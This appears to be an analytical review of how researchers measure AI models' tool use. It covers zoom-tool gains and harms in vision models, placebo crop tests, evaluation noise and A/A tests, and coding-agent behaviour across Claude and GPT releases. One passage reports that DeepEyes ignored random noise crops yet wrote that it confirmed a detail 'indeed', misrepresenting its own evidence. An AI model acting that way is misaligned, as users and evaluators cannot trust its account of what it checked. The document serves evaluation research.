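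In many of the remaining failures, the model didn't call the tool when it should have. On three of the benchmarks, Ma and colleagues found 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool both before and after training, and still failed after training when the tool was available. It hadn't called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers read 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool on 82, which suggests about 220 missed calls among the 271. On the 99 questions where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region in 52 and misread a good crop in 37. In the other 10, the crop was right but the detail was still too hard to make out.

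Rewarding tool calls didn't solve this. With a small bonus for correct answers that included a call, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often both on questions it failed and on questions it could already solve. Call gain and call harm both rose. Someone tracking only the adoption rate would have thought the model was adopting a useful strategy.

### Whether the tool-free score is a fair baseline

Practising with the tool might have caused part of the rise in tool-free accuracy. To check, Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. These results suggest that nearly all of the tool-free improvement would have happened without the tool. The paper's figures for the same models differ slightly between analyses.

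*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found a small difference in the other direction. Its agent used a zoom tool in about 20% of cases early in training and later stopped using it, yet finished about one point ahead of an agent that had never had the tool. The paper suggests that the early calls gave the agent more varied experience to learn from. A one-point difference between two training runs could easily be due to chance.

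Another possible baseline keeps the tool's schema in the prompt but forbids calls, which makes the prompt more like the one used with the working tool. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.6% with this baseline, compared with 48.4% without the schema and 42.2% (in this analysis) with a working tool. Including the schema was apparently enough to cause the whole deficit. This is better evidence that an unused tool can do harm than the drop in Qwen2.5-Instruct's mathematics scores, which was probably chance.

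Qwen3-VL fell further, from 53.0% to 40.0%, but the schema probably wasn't the cause, since the model's schema harm was only about one point when the tool worked. It more likely lost points by trying to use a tool that wasn't usable. Measured from this artificially low score, the tool's benefit to Qwen3-VL would look like 21 points instead of 8. Ma and colleagues sensibly kept the ordinary tool-free prompt as their baseline.

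### Gains and harms that come from chance

A model that samples its answers may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose it solves a question half the time, with or without the tool. The chance that it fails without the tool and succeeds with it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance of the opposite is the same. The question therefore adds 0.25 to both the expected gain and the expected harm, even though the tool has no effect. A question that the model solves with probability p in both conditions adds p(1 − p) to each, which is 0.09 when p is 0.9.

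These false gains and harms cancel in the gap, but they distort the measures of what the tool corrects and spoils. They can also create an apparent trend, because they shrink as a model becomes more consistent and p moves towards 0 or 1, even if its tool use stays the same. Gains and harms shrank together in the later checkpoints of both models that Ma and colleagues trained.

Their study used greedy decoding, which avoids sampling noise because the model always picks the most probable next token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why some chance variation remains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many requests the computer processes together. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may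 then diverge. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's greedy answer to one prompt changed from the 58th token onwards when the computer processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one.

The size of the effect varies widely:

- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7B reasoning model greedily on AIME 2024 with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The standard deviation in accuracy was as high as 9 points with the usual 16-bit arithmetic and almost zero with 32-bit arithmetic.
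- *Instability Floors* (2026), which measured chance variation in clinical decisions, found none in three of four local models under greedy decoding. The fourth had a rate of 2.7%, and a model on a remote server had 2.3%.
- Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, ran agents on phone-assistant tasks three times each with greedy decoding. Mistral-Small-3.2 solved 63.8% of the tasks at least once but only 38.2% every time.

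In the phone-assistant tests, the outcome varied between runs for about a quarter of the tasks, and any two runs disagreed on an average of 17% of all tasks. Comparing two identical conditions would therefore show a gain and a harm of about 8.5 points each. Part of this variation may come from GPT-4o, which played the user and could phrase its replies differently each time. A question about an image involves fewer steps, so Ma and colleagues' results are probably much more stable. Even so, a schema term of one point, like Qwen3-VL's, is too small to interpret.

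Greedy decoding also can't separate the effect of a tool from the effect of simply changing the prompt. Adding an unrelated paragraph might flip some close answers too, and greedy decoding would make those flips repeatable even though the tool didn't cause them. A tester could measure this effect by comparing two tool-free prompts that differ only in irrelevant wording.

When answers are sampled, a second tool-free run provides the correction. Comparing two sets of runs from the same system in this way is called an A/A test. In the 100-question example, suppose the second tool-free run also scores 60, but solves 6 of the 40 questions the first run failed and fails 6 of the 60 it solved. The tool-available run had 8 gains and 4 losses, which is 2 more gains and 2 fewer losses than trying again without the tool. The gap is still +4, but the losses no longer suggest that the tool did harm.

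The same correction works for each question. If the model solves a question with probability p without the tool and q with it, subtracting the chance terms leaves a gain of (1 − p)(q − p) and a harm of p(p − q). Both are zero when p equals q, and the gain minus the harm is q − p, the question's true contribution to the gap. To correct the call terms, a tester can check how a second tool-free run did on only the questions that led to a call.

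Ma and colleagues didn't make this correction, but they checked whether the crops behind the call gains were useful. Human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro agreed that the crop helped in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 call gains and in 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82. Some of Qwen2.5-VL's other 30 may be answers that changed for reasons unrelated to the crop.

Averaging several runs per question makes all of these estimates more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise from a model's varying answers from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging runs reduces only the first kind, which was usually the larger when Wang compared pairs of models question by question. On a coding benchmark of 164 questions, a difference between two models has to reach about 11 points to be significant when a tester compares only single-run averages. Pairing the questions and averaging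 repeated runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. *OpenVisTool* (2026) reports results for vision models with and without tools as averages over four runs.

Testers have to run some newer models repeatedly because they can't request greedy decoding. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

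### When releases replace checkpoints

Splitting a change in score into tool-free and tool-induced parts works as well for two product releases as for two checkpoints, because it needs only the two scores from each version. The contribution ratio can't be calculated from two releases because it needs a curve through many points.

One example comes from *Section 6*, a web digest of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The test, FigQA, consists of questions about figures in biology papers, and the tools were an image cropper and a Python sandbox.

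| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 58.5% | 79.7% | +21.2 |
| With tools | 75.1% | 89.0% | +13.9 |
| Gap, in points | +16.6 | +9.3 | −7.3 |

The tool-induced change is negative, but Mythos Preview had less room to gain, as did GPT-5 in the sandbox study. As a share of the questions each model failed without tools, the gap between scores with and without tools grew from 40% to 46%. Qwen3-VL's absolute gap also shrank during training, mainly because the model had fewer failures left to correct. As a share of its tool-free failures, the gap fell from 18% to 16%.

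The cause of a tool-induced change is harder to identify between releases than between training checkpoints. Ma and colleagues' checkpoints shared the same schema, harness and image processing, and differed only in how much training they had received. Two releases may differ in any of these. Before comparing its models, Anthropic expanded the Python tools and replaced an answer-grading model that had problems with formatting. It therefore retested the older models with the new setup.

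It is hard to compare how well different versions use the tool because each version fails different questions. The questions that a stronger model still fails tend to be harder, so its correction rate may fall even if it uses the tool more skillfully. Ma and colleagues addressed this by measuring the rate on two sets of questions. On those the model had failed before training, the share it answered correctly after calling the tool rose substantially. But by the end of training it could solve many of them without the tool, so the rise doesn't show that it zoomed any better. On the questions it failed without the tool both before and after training, the rate improved little. The equivalent for two releases is the set of questions that both fail without the tool, as suggested earlier for mathematics problems. These should be chosen over several runs so that a question doesn't qualify because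 of one unlucky answer.

### Replacing what the tool returns

A replacement test can show whether the model used what the tool returned, which comparing scores with and without the tool can't. The model goes through the same steps but receives useless content, like a placebo in medicine. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), which applies the idea to visual information inside a model, recommends trying blank content, random content and, where possible, ideal content. If the score hardly changes with blank or random content, the benefit must come from something else, such as the extra computation. Testing with ideal content shows whether the model could use good information if it had it.

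Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran a test of this kind on six models with a zoom tool. Whenever a model asked for a crop, the harness returned a crop of the same shape from a random part of the image. The scores below are for V*, a 191-question benchmark and one of the six that Ma and colleagues used. For the "forced answer" column, the researchers told any model that reached the 12-call limit to answer at once.

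| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
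| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 1.1 | 6.5 |

DeepEyes and Thyme each scored about the same with random crops as with their own, but for different reasons. DeepEyes called the tool about once per question but apparently ignored the result. When the harness sent it visual noise instead of an image of a glove, it wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material and answered as before. Thyme called the tool on at most a tenth of the questions, so replacing its crops could hardly affect its score. Reports of a replacement test should therefore include the adoption rate.

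The large drops need to be interpreted just as carefully. Qwen3-VL-8B's drop with random crops shows that it paid attention to them, but greatly overstates how much real crops help. The model lost 60.7 points, whereas real crops had added only 6.9. It often noticed that a crop was wrong and asked again until it ran out of calls, which counted as a wrong answer. Forcing an answer recovered 42.6 of the lost points, but the model still scored 11 points lower than it did with no tool, so the random crops must have misled or distracted it as well as depriving it of useful detail. Blank crops were less disruptive, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% with them even without forced answers.

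To avoid these chain reactions, Wang and colleagues also tested single calls. They stopped the model just after it received a crop, made it start its answer, and recorded the probability it gave each option. Then they repeated this from the same point with a random crop. They measured the correct option's lead over the most probable wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1. For DeepEyes, a real crop increased the lead by 0.41 on average and a random crop by 0.36, so most of the apparent benefit came from having made a call at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.20 and 0.00, so the content of its crops mattered, although in 64% of its calls the correct option already led by more than 0.95 before the crop arrived.

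A tool can outperform a placebo version that returns nothing useful and still leave the model worse off than with no tool. *Are Tools All We Need?* gave GPT-4.1-mini school mathematics problems with irrelevant details added. The model scored 90.7% by plain reasoning, 48.8% with a placebo calculator, and 76.6% with a working one. The working calculator raised the score by 28 points over the placebo but left it 14 points below plain reasoning. The placebo comparison shows whether the tool's results matter, but deciding whether to offer the tool at all requires the tool-free score.

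### A memory that suggests the next tool

Replacement tests also work on the components that developers build around tools. Hwang and colleagues tested tool-graph memory, which records which tool followed which in earlier successful runs and uses that record to suggest the next tool. The version they examined most closely, H-EPM, suggests two tools at each step and lets the agent write summaries of its progress. Across nine models and two benchmarks, H-EPM significantly improved the score in 4 of 18 comparisons. It used 2.7 times as many model calls on the phone-assistant tasks.

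To find out where the gains came from, Hwang and colleagues replaced the suggested tools with random ones, removed the suggestions, or supplied the correct next tool every time. They also tested the plain agent with an instruction not to give up before trying the available tools. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages of three runs on 207 phone-assistant tasks.

| Condition | Mistral-Small-3.2 | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 E4B |
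|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| H-EPM, random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
| H-EPM, no suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| H-EPM, correct suggestions | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| Plain agent with instruction | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |

For Mistral, removing the suggestions left the gain almost intact, and the instruction alone produced 84% of it. For gpt-oss-20b, random suggestions and the instruction each did better than the real memory. Gemma gained nothing from the memory but improved with the instruction. The paper says that random or missing suggestions retain most of the gain. That is too strong for Mistral, where random suggestions kept less than half. Bad suggestions may have hurt that agent's performance, so the version with no suggestions is the better control.

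Correct suggestions raised Mistral's and Gemma's scores well above every other condition in the table, so the test could have detected a useful memory, at least for those two models. H-EPM's own suggestions were usually wrong. The researchers examined 86 decisive moments in the tasks where H-EPM helped Mistral and found a correct suggestion at only 30% of them. At another 50%, the agent called the right tool despite a wrong suggestion.

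Hwang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from making more tool calls. Mistral made twice as many calls as the plain agent in the tasks that H-EPM turned from failures into successes, and 1.4 times as many in the tasks that still failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because finishing a task takes more calls than giving up early.

Besides encouraging persistence, the instruction also told the agent what to do when a call fails: "first resolve what it depends on, then call it again". Many of the tasks test this, for instance by requiring the agent to switch off low-battery mode before it can turn on the phone's mobile connection. Testing a shorter instruction that asked only for more attempts would show how much of the improvement came from persistence and how much from the advice.

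## Coding agents over successive model releases

Software repair probably offers the best public record of how tool use changes from one release to the next. The model receives a code repository and a description of a fault, changes the code, and succeeds if hidden tests pass. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced an automated way to collect such tasks from GitHub. Its leaderboard tests new models on recent tasks, using the same simple harness and prompts for every model.

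*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 trajectories from this leaderboard, covering 117 models in 125 configurations. Each configuration combines a model with a harness and options such as reasoning effort. The paper's comparisons between releases use a smaller panel of 110 Python tasks from March to May 2026, with five runs per task.

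### Checking the parser

Harnesses record the same action differently. One may log an edit as a call to an editing tool, and another as a shell command that overwrites a file. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote a parser that uses pattern rules to sort each tool call into one of ten categories, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file, running tests or inspecting changes with a command like `git diff`.

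To check the parser, they drew 500 calls from trajectories they hadn't used when writing the rules, and had six models from six companies label them. If at least five models agreed on a label, it became the reference. The models reached that agreement on the main action for 94% of the calls, and the parser matched 82.4% of those reference labels. It was better at identifying how a model read a file (96.6%) and worse at identifying whether a change created, edited or deleted one (68.8%).

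The 82.4% doesn't translate directly into an error rate. The sample over-represents rare and ambiguous calls, which lowers the figure, but excluding the calls on which the six models were divided raises it. No human labelled the calls, so a mistake common to all six models would go unnoticed. The published rates also pool all systems, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the parser misreads one release more often than another.

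### Matched pairs and an A/A test

A model that fails more often may also search and test more, simply because it gets stuck. To rule this out, Badertdinov and Golubev compared systems with almost equal solve rates. They found 60 pairs that used the same harness but different models, and whose solve rates were within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair on six measures:

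- Tool calls per run
- The share of calls spent exploring, searching and reading
- Successful changes to files other than tests
- Test runs
- Immediate repeats of a failed command
- Calls after the last productive step, meaning the last such change or passing test

For each measure, they took the difference between the two systems on every shared task and calculated a 95% interval for the average difference by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the tasks, with repeats allowed, to see how much the average varies. They counted two systems as different on a measure if the interval excluded zero.

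The researchers used an A/A test to measure how many intervals exclude zero by chance. For each system in the pairs, they took four of the five runs of each task, split them at random into two halves, and compared the halves as if they came from different systems. They did this for 100 random splits.

| Measures that differed | Matched pairs | Halves of the same system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 100% | 30.5% |
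| At least two | 100% | 6.4% |
| At least three | 96.7% | 0.78% |

Chance therefore can't explain the differences between the matched pairs. The first row also shows that an analyst who compares releases on six measures and reports whichever one changed will often report noise. At least one measure showed a false difference in 30.5% of comparisons, close to the 31% (1 − 0.94^6) expected if all six varied independently and each had a false-difference rate of 6%. The paper gives individual rates for three of the measures, all between 6.0% and 6.6%.

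The test detects that two systems differ but doesn't measure by how much. Two different models rarely behave identically, and five runs on each of dozens of tasks are enough to detect even small differences. Also, the two halves of the A/A split come from the same collection of runs, so comparing them can't reveal a change in the harness, or in how a company serves its model, from one month to another. For releases months apart, a stricter A/A test would rerun the old version when the new one comes out and compare those runs with the old version's original runs.

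Systems with equal solve rates may also solve different tasks. The paper partly addresses this with three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five runs. On one of them, Opus 5 averaged 62.4 tool calls and 12.4 test runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. The researchers selected these tasks as illustrations, so the gaps may be larger than usual. The paper's excerpts aren't always typical. One shows GPT-5.6 Sol running tests without a flag that shortens the output. The paper presents this as part of the model's style, but the model used the flag in 99.4% of its test runs across the panel.

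Agents' habits seem to persist from one repository to another. Badertdinov and Golubev measured eight aspects of behaviour in 111 systems, without using solve rates, call counts or tool names. They calculated each system's profile on these measures from half of the 413 Python repositories and looked for the closest match among the profiles from the other half. The closest match was the same system 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. They caution that systems attempted different mixtures of tasks, which may have made them easier to recognise.

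### Four releases of Claude Opus and three of GPT

The next table shows results from the generic harness on the 110 tasks. The Claude models ran at High reasoning effort and the GPT models at Medium. The command `sed -n` prints chosen lines of a file, and the quiet flag shortens test output.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
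| Tool calls per run | 47.2 | 42.8 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 12.8 |
| Reads, share of calls | 32.3% | 28.4% | 25.8% | 27.8% | 29.2% | 26.4% | 30.3% |
| Reads that used `sed -n` | 6.9% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 87.4% | 76.4% |
| Edits made by Python script | 0.3% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 55.1% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| Test runs with the quiet flag | 22.7% | 71.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

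The paper correctly says that use of `sed -n` rose from 6.9% in Opus 4.6 to 57.7% in Opus 5, but the whole increase came with Opus 4.7, and the share barely changed afterwards. The number of calls fell for two releases and then returned to its original level, so comparing only Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 would show no change, even though Opus 4.8 made 30% fewer calls than Opus 4.6.

The table has no error margins, but another comparison gives a rough guide. When the researchers compared two effort settings of Opus 4.8 with two runs per task, the 95% interval for the difference in calls extended about 6 calls either way. The fall of 14 calls from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and the rise of 14 to Opus 5 are therefore probably real, while the fall of 4 from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could be chance.

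The GPT models' call count fell by half in a single step, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The amount of work may not have halved, because one call can contain several commands. On one of the three illustrative tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6 calls per run but at least 14.6 actions (4.6 exploring and reading actions, 4.6 test runs and 5.4 inspections of its changes), not counting edits. Some calls must therefore have contained more than one action. If GPT-5.4 combined actions less often, that accounts for part of the apparent fall.

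#### What the `sed -n` figure measures

A high share of `sed -n` reads is an imperfect sign that a model is reading only the relevant part of a file, a strategy the paper calls "targeted line-range slicing". The command can also print large ranges, as when GPT-5.6 Sol used it in one excerpt to print lines 1 to 800 of a file.

A model can also read part of a file without `sed -n`. SWE-rebench's published system prompt includes commands that open a file at a given line and scroll up and down. If Opus 4.6 mostly used those, Opus 4.7 may differ in its choice of command but not in its strategy. The parser also records whether each read covered a whole file or a limited range, whichever command was used, and this field matched the reference labels in every audited case. Reporting it for each release would largely settle whether the strategy changed.

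If the harness still used the same prompt in spring 2026, the prompt helps show which habits were uninstructed. It mentions `sed` as available but tells the model to prefer the harness's own commands where they apply, so reading with `sed -n` went against the guidance. The prompt also advises the model to write a script that reproduces the fault, rerun it after the fix, and check that existing tests pass. The number of test runs in this study therefore isn't evidence of an uninstructed strategy, although the choice to run them quietly might be.

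### The same model in a different harness

Badertdinov and Golubev also examined models in their makers' coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table shows the shares of reads and edits made with the harness's own tools, and the share of edits made in two other ways.

| Model and harness | Reads with harness tools | Edits with harness tools | Edits by shell redirection | Edits by Python script |
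|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, generic | 5.5% | 37.0% | 24.4% | 4.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 90.5% | 92.4% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, generic | 0.0% | 0.5% | 14.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0.0% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 54.6% |

The harness affected the use of `sed -n` more than any release after Opus 4.7 did. At High effort, Opus 4.8 used the command for 61.0% of its file reads in the generic harness and 2.8% in Claude Code, where models relied almost entirely on the built-in read tool. Someone studying successive Opus models only in Claude Code could easily have missed the change that came with Opus 4.7.

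GPT-5.5's habit of editing with Python scripts was more consistent across harnesses. Scripts accounted for 69.0% of its edits in the generic harness and still 54.6% in Codex, which has its own editing tool. A habit that appears in both harnesses is better evidence about the model than one that appears in only one, though two harnesses are a small sample.

A product harness can run some steps on a model other than the main one. SWE-rebench (2026) reports that in its November 2025 round, about 30% of the steps in Claude Code came from the smaller Haiku 4.5, although the main model was Opus 4.5. A trajectory from such a run therefore combines the behavior of two models.

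SWE-rebench also changed its generic harness in February 2026, removing worked demonstrations from its prompts and dropping a limit of 80 steps per run. The demonstration in one published prompt shows an agent creating and editing a file with the harness's own commands, so removing it also removed guidance about tools. The step limit could hide a change in run length. In October 2025, for example, GLM-4.6 reached it about twice as often as GLM-4.5. The release table avoids both problems because its tasks date from March 2026 or later. Extending it back to 2025 would mean comparing prompts as well as models.

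The harness also affects solve rates, but not always in the same direction. On 57 SWE-rebench tasks from early 2026, Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% in the generic harness and 58.4% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 solved 62.8% in the generic harness and 58.3% in Codex. This may be because Claude Code and Codex sometimes ask the user a question, which can end an automated run before the model has changed anything. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), found the reverse on another benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of tasks in a terminal-only harness and 54.7% in Codex, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model rose from 37.4% to 52.1%. Many more combinations of models and harnesses would therefore need to be tested to estimate how much of a score is due to the model.

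### Reasoning effort

Changing the effort setting can alter behaviour more than a new release does. In the generic harness, raising GPT-5.5's effort from Medium to xHigh increased its average number of calls from 24.2 to 43.4. At Medium, the averages for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by only 0.2 calls.

Badertdinov and Golubev measured the effect in more detail for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with two runs per task at each setting. The last column shows the change from Low to xHigh with its 95% interval.

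| Measure | Low | Medium | xHigh | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 | +12.7 (11.0 to 14.5) |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Runs that inspected the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% | +54.1 points (45.9 to 61.8) |
| Calls after the last productive step | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | −0.5 (−5.6 to 2.5) |

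More than half of the extra calls went to exploring and reading, and there is no clear sign of more testing. The largest relative change was in the adoption rate in the fourth row. The model reviewed its finished changes before submitting them in about one in eight runs at Low effort and two in three at xHigh. Longer runs probably don't explain this increase, because the number of calls after the last productive step hardly changed. The model apparently used those calls differently. If two releases were run at different effort settings and showed the same jump, it would look like a newly learned habit of checking.

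Matching effort settings by name only partly solves this, since a company can change how much work "High" produces from one release to the next. The names are even less comparable between companies. GPT-5.5 at xHigh made about as many calls per run (43.4) as Opus 4.7 did at High (42.8). The three illustrative tasks come from a panel in which Opus 5 ran at High and GPT-5.6 Sol at Medium, so some of the contrast between the two models may come from effort.

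### Measuring the distance to a known fix

The trajectories that Gupta and colleagues collected in their own harness, Simple Strands Agent, allow a second comparison of coding models. Besides pattern rules, they used a judging model, Claude Opus 4.6, to label every tool call. They gave the judge each call along with the calls around it, and it chose from fixed lists to label the type of action, the type of file, the phase of the work, and whether a test belonged to the project or was a temporary script written by the coding model.

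The surrounding calls help the judge interpret a command whose purpose depends on what came before. But the paper's description of the judge includes no comparison with human labels, and the judge, Opus 4.6, labelled its own trajectories as well as those of other models.

Their backtracking rule needs no judge. It treats a set of changes to the code as a collection of lines, each marked as added to or removed from a particular file. If d(t) is the collection of lines that the model has changed by time t, and P is a fix known to pass the tests, the distance to a solution is

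D(t) = 1 − max over P of |d(t) ∩ P| / |P|

The fraction is the share of a known fix that the model has reproduced, and the maximum selects the fix it has reproduced most fully. D starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model has reproduced an entire fix. Extra lines don't count against the model, since many are harmless.

Most of the known fixes came from the runs themselves. In the main experiment, 21 models attempted each task five times, and every successful attempt among those 105 supplied a fix. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks, 474 tasks had at least one successful run. For the other 26, the researchers used the benchmark's official fix. A successful run's final version always counts as a known fix, so its distance ends at 0 even if no other run found the same solution.

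An edit counts as backtracking if it increases the distance D. The backtracking rate is the number of backtracking edits divided by the number of edits that change D. Depth is the current D minus the lowest D reached so far, which measures the progress the model has lost and not yet recovered.

In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to repair a function in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy.

| Step | Action | Distance | Lowest so far | Depth |
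|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Fixed the reported fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Undid the fix to test the original code | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Fixed a second fault it had found | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Restored the first fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One of the four edits increased the distance, so this run's backtracking rate is 25%. After step 3, the distance is 0.5 because the model had made only one of the two repairs in the run's own final version. The code would already have passed the hidden tests after step 1. The model undid its fix as an experiment, which uncovered a fault that the task hadn't mentioned.

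Backtracking can also be a mistake. On another task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a correct 12-line fix with its first edit, then replaced it with code that shared only one of those lines. It never recovered the fix and failed the task. The measure counts both kinds of reversal the same way, so a high rate could mean careful experiments or lost solutions.

The rate also depends on which commands a model uses to carry out an experiment. In the Astropy run, Gemini undid its fix with `git checkout`. A model can run the same experiment by setting its changes aside with `git stash` and restoring them with `git stash pop`, which the researchers deliberately don't count as backtracking. Two models with the same strategy could therefore have different rates. The researchers also can't fully reconstruct the intermediate versions of code edited by Python scripts, so they could miss some reversals by models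 that often edit this way, as GPT-5.5 did in the SWE-rebench harness.

### Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Both models solved 80.8% of SWE-Bench-Verified tasks, so this comparison works like one of the matched pairs. The first four rows below come from successful runs.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking rate | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Highest average depth | 0.014 | 0.047 |
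| Runs that wrote the fix in one edit | 70% | 77% |
| Spread in when runs were halfway to a fix | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Undo commands per edit, from labelled calls | 8.7% | 14.0% |

The spread is the interquartile range (the range covered by the middle half of the runs), expressed as a fraction of run length. The timing of Gemini's progress was much less consistent.

Gupta and colleagues write that Gemini's backtracking was three times as high as Opus's. That is true of the highest average depth, but the backtracking rate was only one and a half times as high. The last row gives some support for the difference because it comes from labels on the commands instead of reconstructed code. The two methods aren't fully independent, since undoing a correct edit affects both.

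The paper doesn't report an A/A test, although its five runs per task would allow one. With about 2,000 successful runs per model, ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly five points, unless a few tasks account for most of the reversals.

The models also tested their work differently. Opus began writing and running its own temporary tests early, and ran the project's existing tests more and more in the second half. Gemini relied on temporary tests almost throughout and ran the project's tests only near the end.

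Gemini's high backtracking rate fell on harder tasks. SWE-Bench-Pro has 731 tasks that require larger changes, and its public version lets a model find later fixes in the repository's history. On this benchmark, the rates were 0.4% for Opus and 1.7% for Gemini. Part of this drop would occur even if Gemini undid the same number of edits per task. If a fix takes one edit and the model undoes and repeats it, one of three edits is backtracking, or 33%. If a fix takes ten edits and the model undoes and repeats one, the rate is 1 in 12, or 8%.

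### Which differences were uninstructed

The harness encourages tool use in different words for different model families, so some differences may come from the prompts. The paper's appendices include the prompts each model received.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.6, Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Verified | Both, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a script to reproduce the fault | Requested | Requested | Requested |
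| Making more than 100 tool calls | Requested | Not requested | Not requested |
| Writing its own tests before starting | Requested | Not requested | Not requested |
| Running the project's existing tests | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |
| Undoing a fix to compare results | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, Opus's early temporary tests and total number of calls therefore don't count as uninstructed. Gemini's temporary tests were partly instructed too, because every prompt includes instructions to write a script that reproduces the fault and rerun it after the fix. The clearest uninstructed strategies are running the project's existing tests, which became Opus's main activity late in its runs, and undoing a fix to check the original behaviour, as Gemini did in the Astropy run.

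SWE-Bench-Pro provides a fairer comparison because it gave both models the same prompt. Gupta and colleagues report that the two still differed clearly in how they divided their calls between editing and testing. The extra encouragement Opus received on SWE-Bench-Verified therefore can't be the only cause of the difference, though it may have increased it. Running both models with the same prompt on SWE-Bench-Verified would measure any such effect.

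Tool descriptions also differed. The shell tool description for GPT models suggests `sed -n` for viewing a range of lines and gives an example, while the one for the basic shell tool used with Claude and Gemini doesn't. A GPT model that uses `sed -n` in Simple Strands Agent may therefore just be following the description. In the SWE-rebench harness, the same habit went against the preference stated in the prompt. Pooling `sed -n` counts from both harnesses would mix instructed and uninstructed behaviour.

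On Deep-SWE, a benchmark of 113 larger tasks, every model's prompt includes instructions to run the existing tests before making changes and again at the end, so even Opus's late test runs count as following instructions.

### Later Opus releases under the second measure

Gupta and colleagues later added newer models, so their distance measure can also be tracked across releases. The last column shows the average point in a run at which the code came within 0.1 of a known fix. Except for the solve rates, these figures cover only successful runs.

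| Benchmark and release | Solved | Backtracking rate | Fix nearly complete at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 9.4% | 79% of the run |
| Verified, Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 9.3% | 47% |
| Verified, Opus 5 | 96.6% | 9.0% | 37% |
| Deep-SWE, Opus 4.8 | 61.3% | 1.2% | 79% |
| Deep-SWE, Opus 5 | 72.6% | 1.6% | 89% |
| Deep-SWE, Opus 5.5 | 74.3% | 2.0% | 95% |

On SWE-Bench-Verified, the backtracking rate hardly changed while the solve rate rose by 16 points, which suggests that Opus improved without becoming less likely to undo its work. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the fix came much earlier in the run on SWE-Bench-Verified and much later on Deep-SWE.

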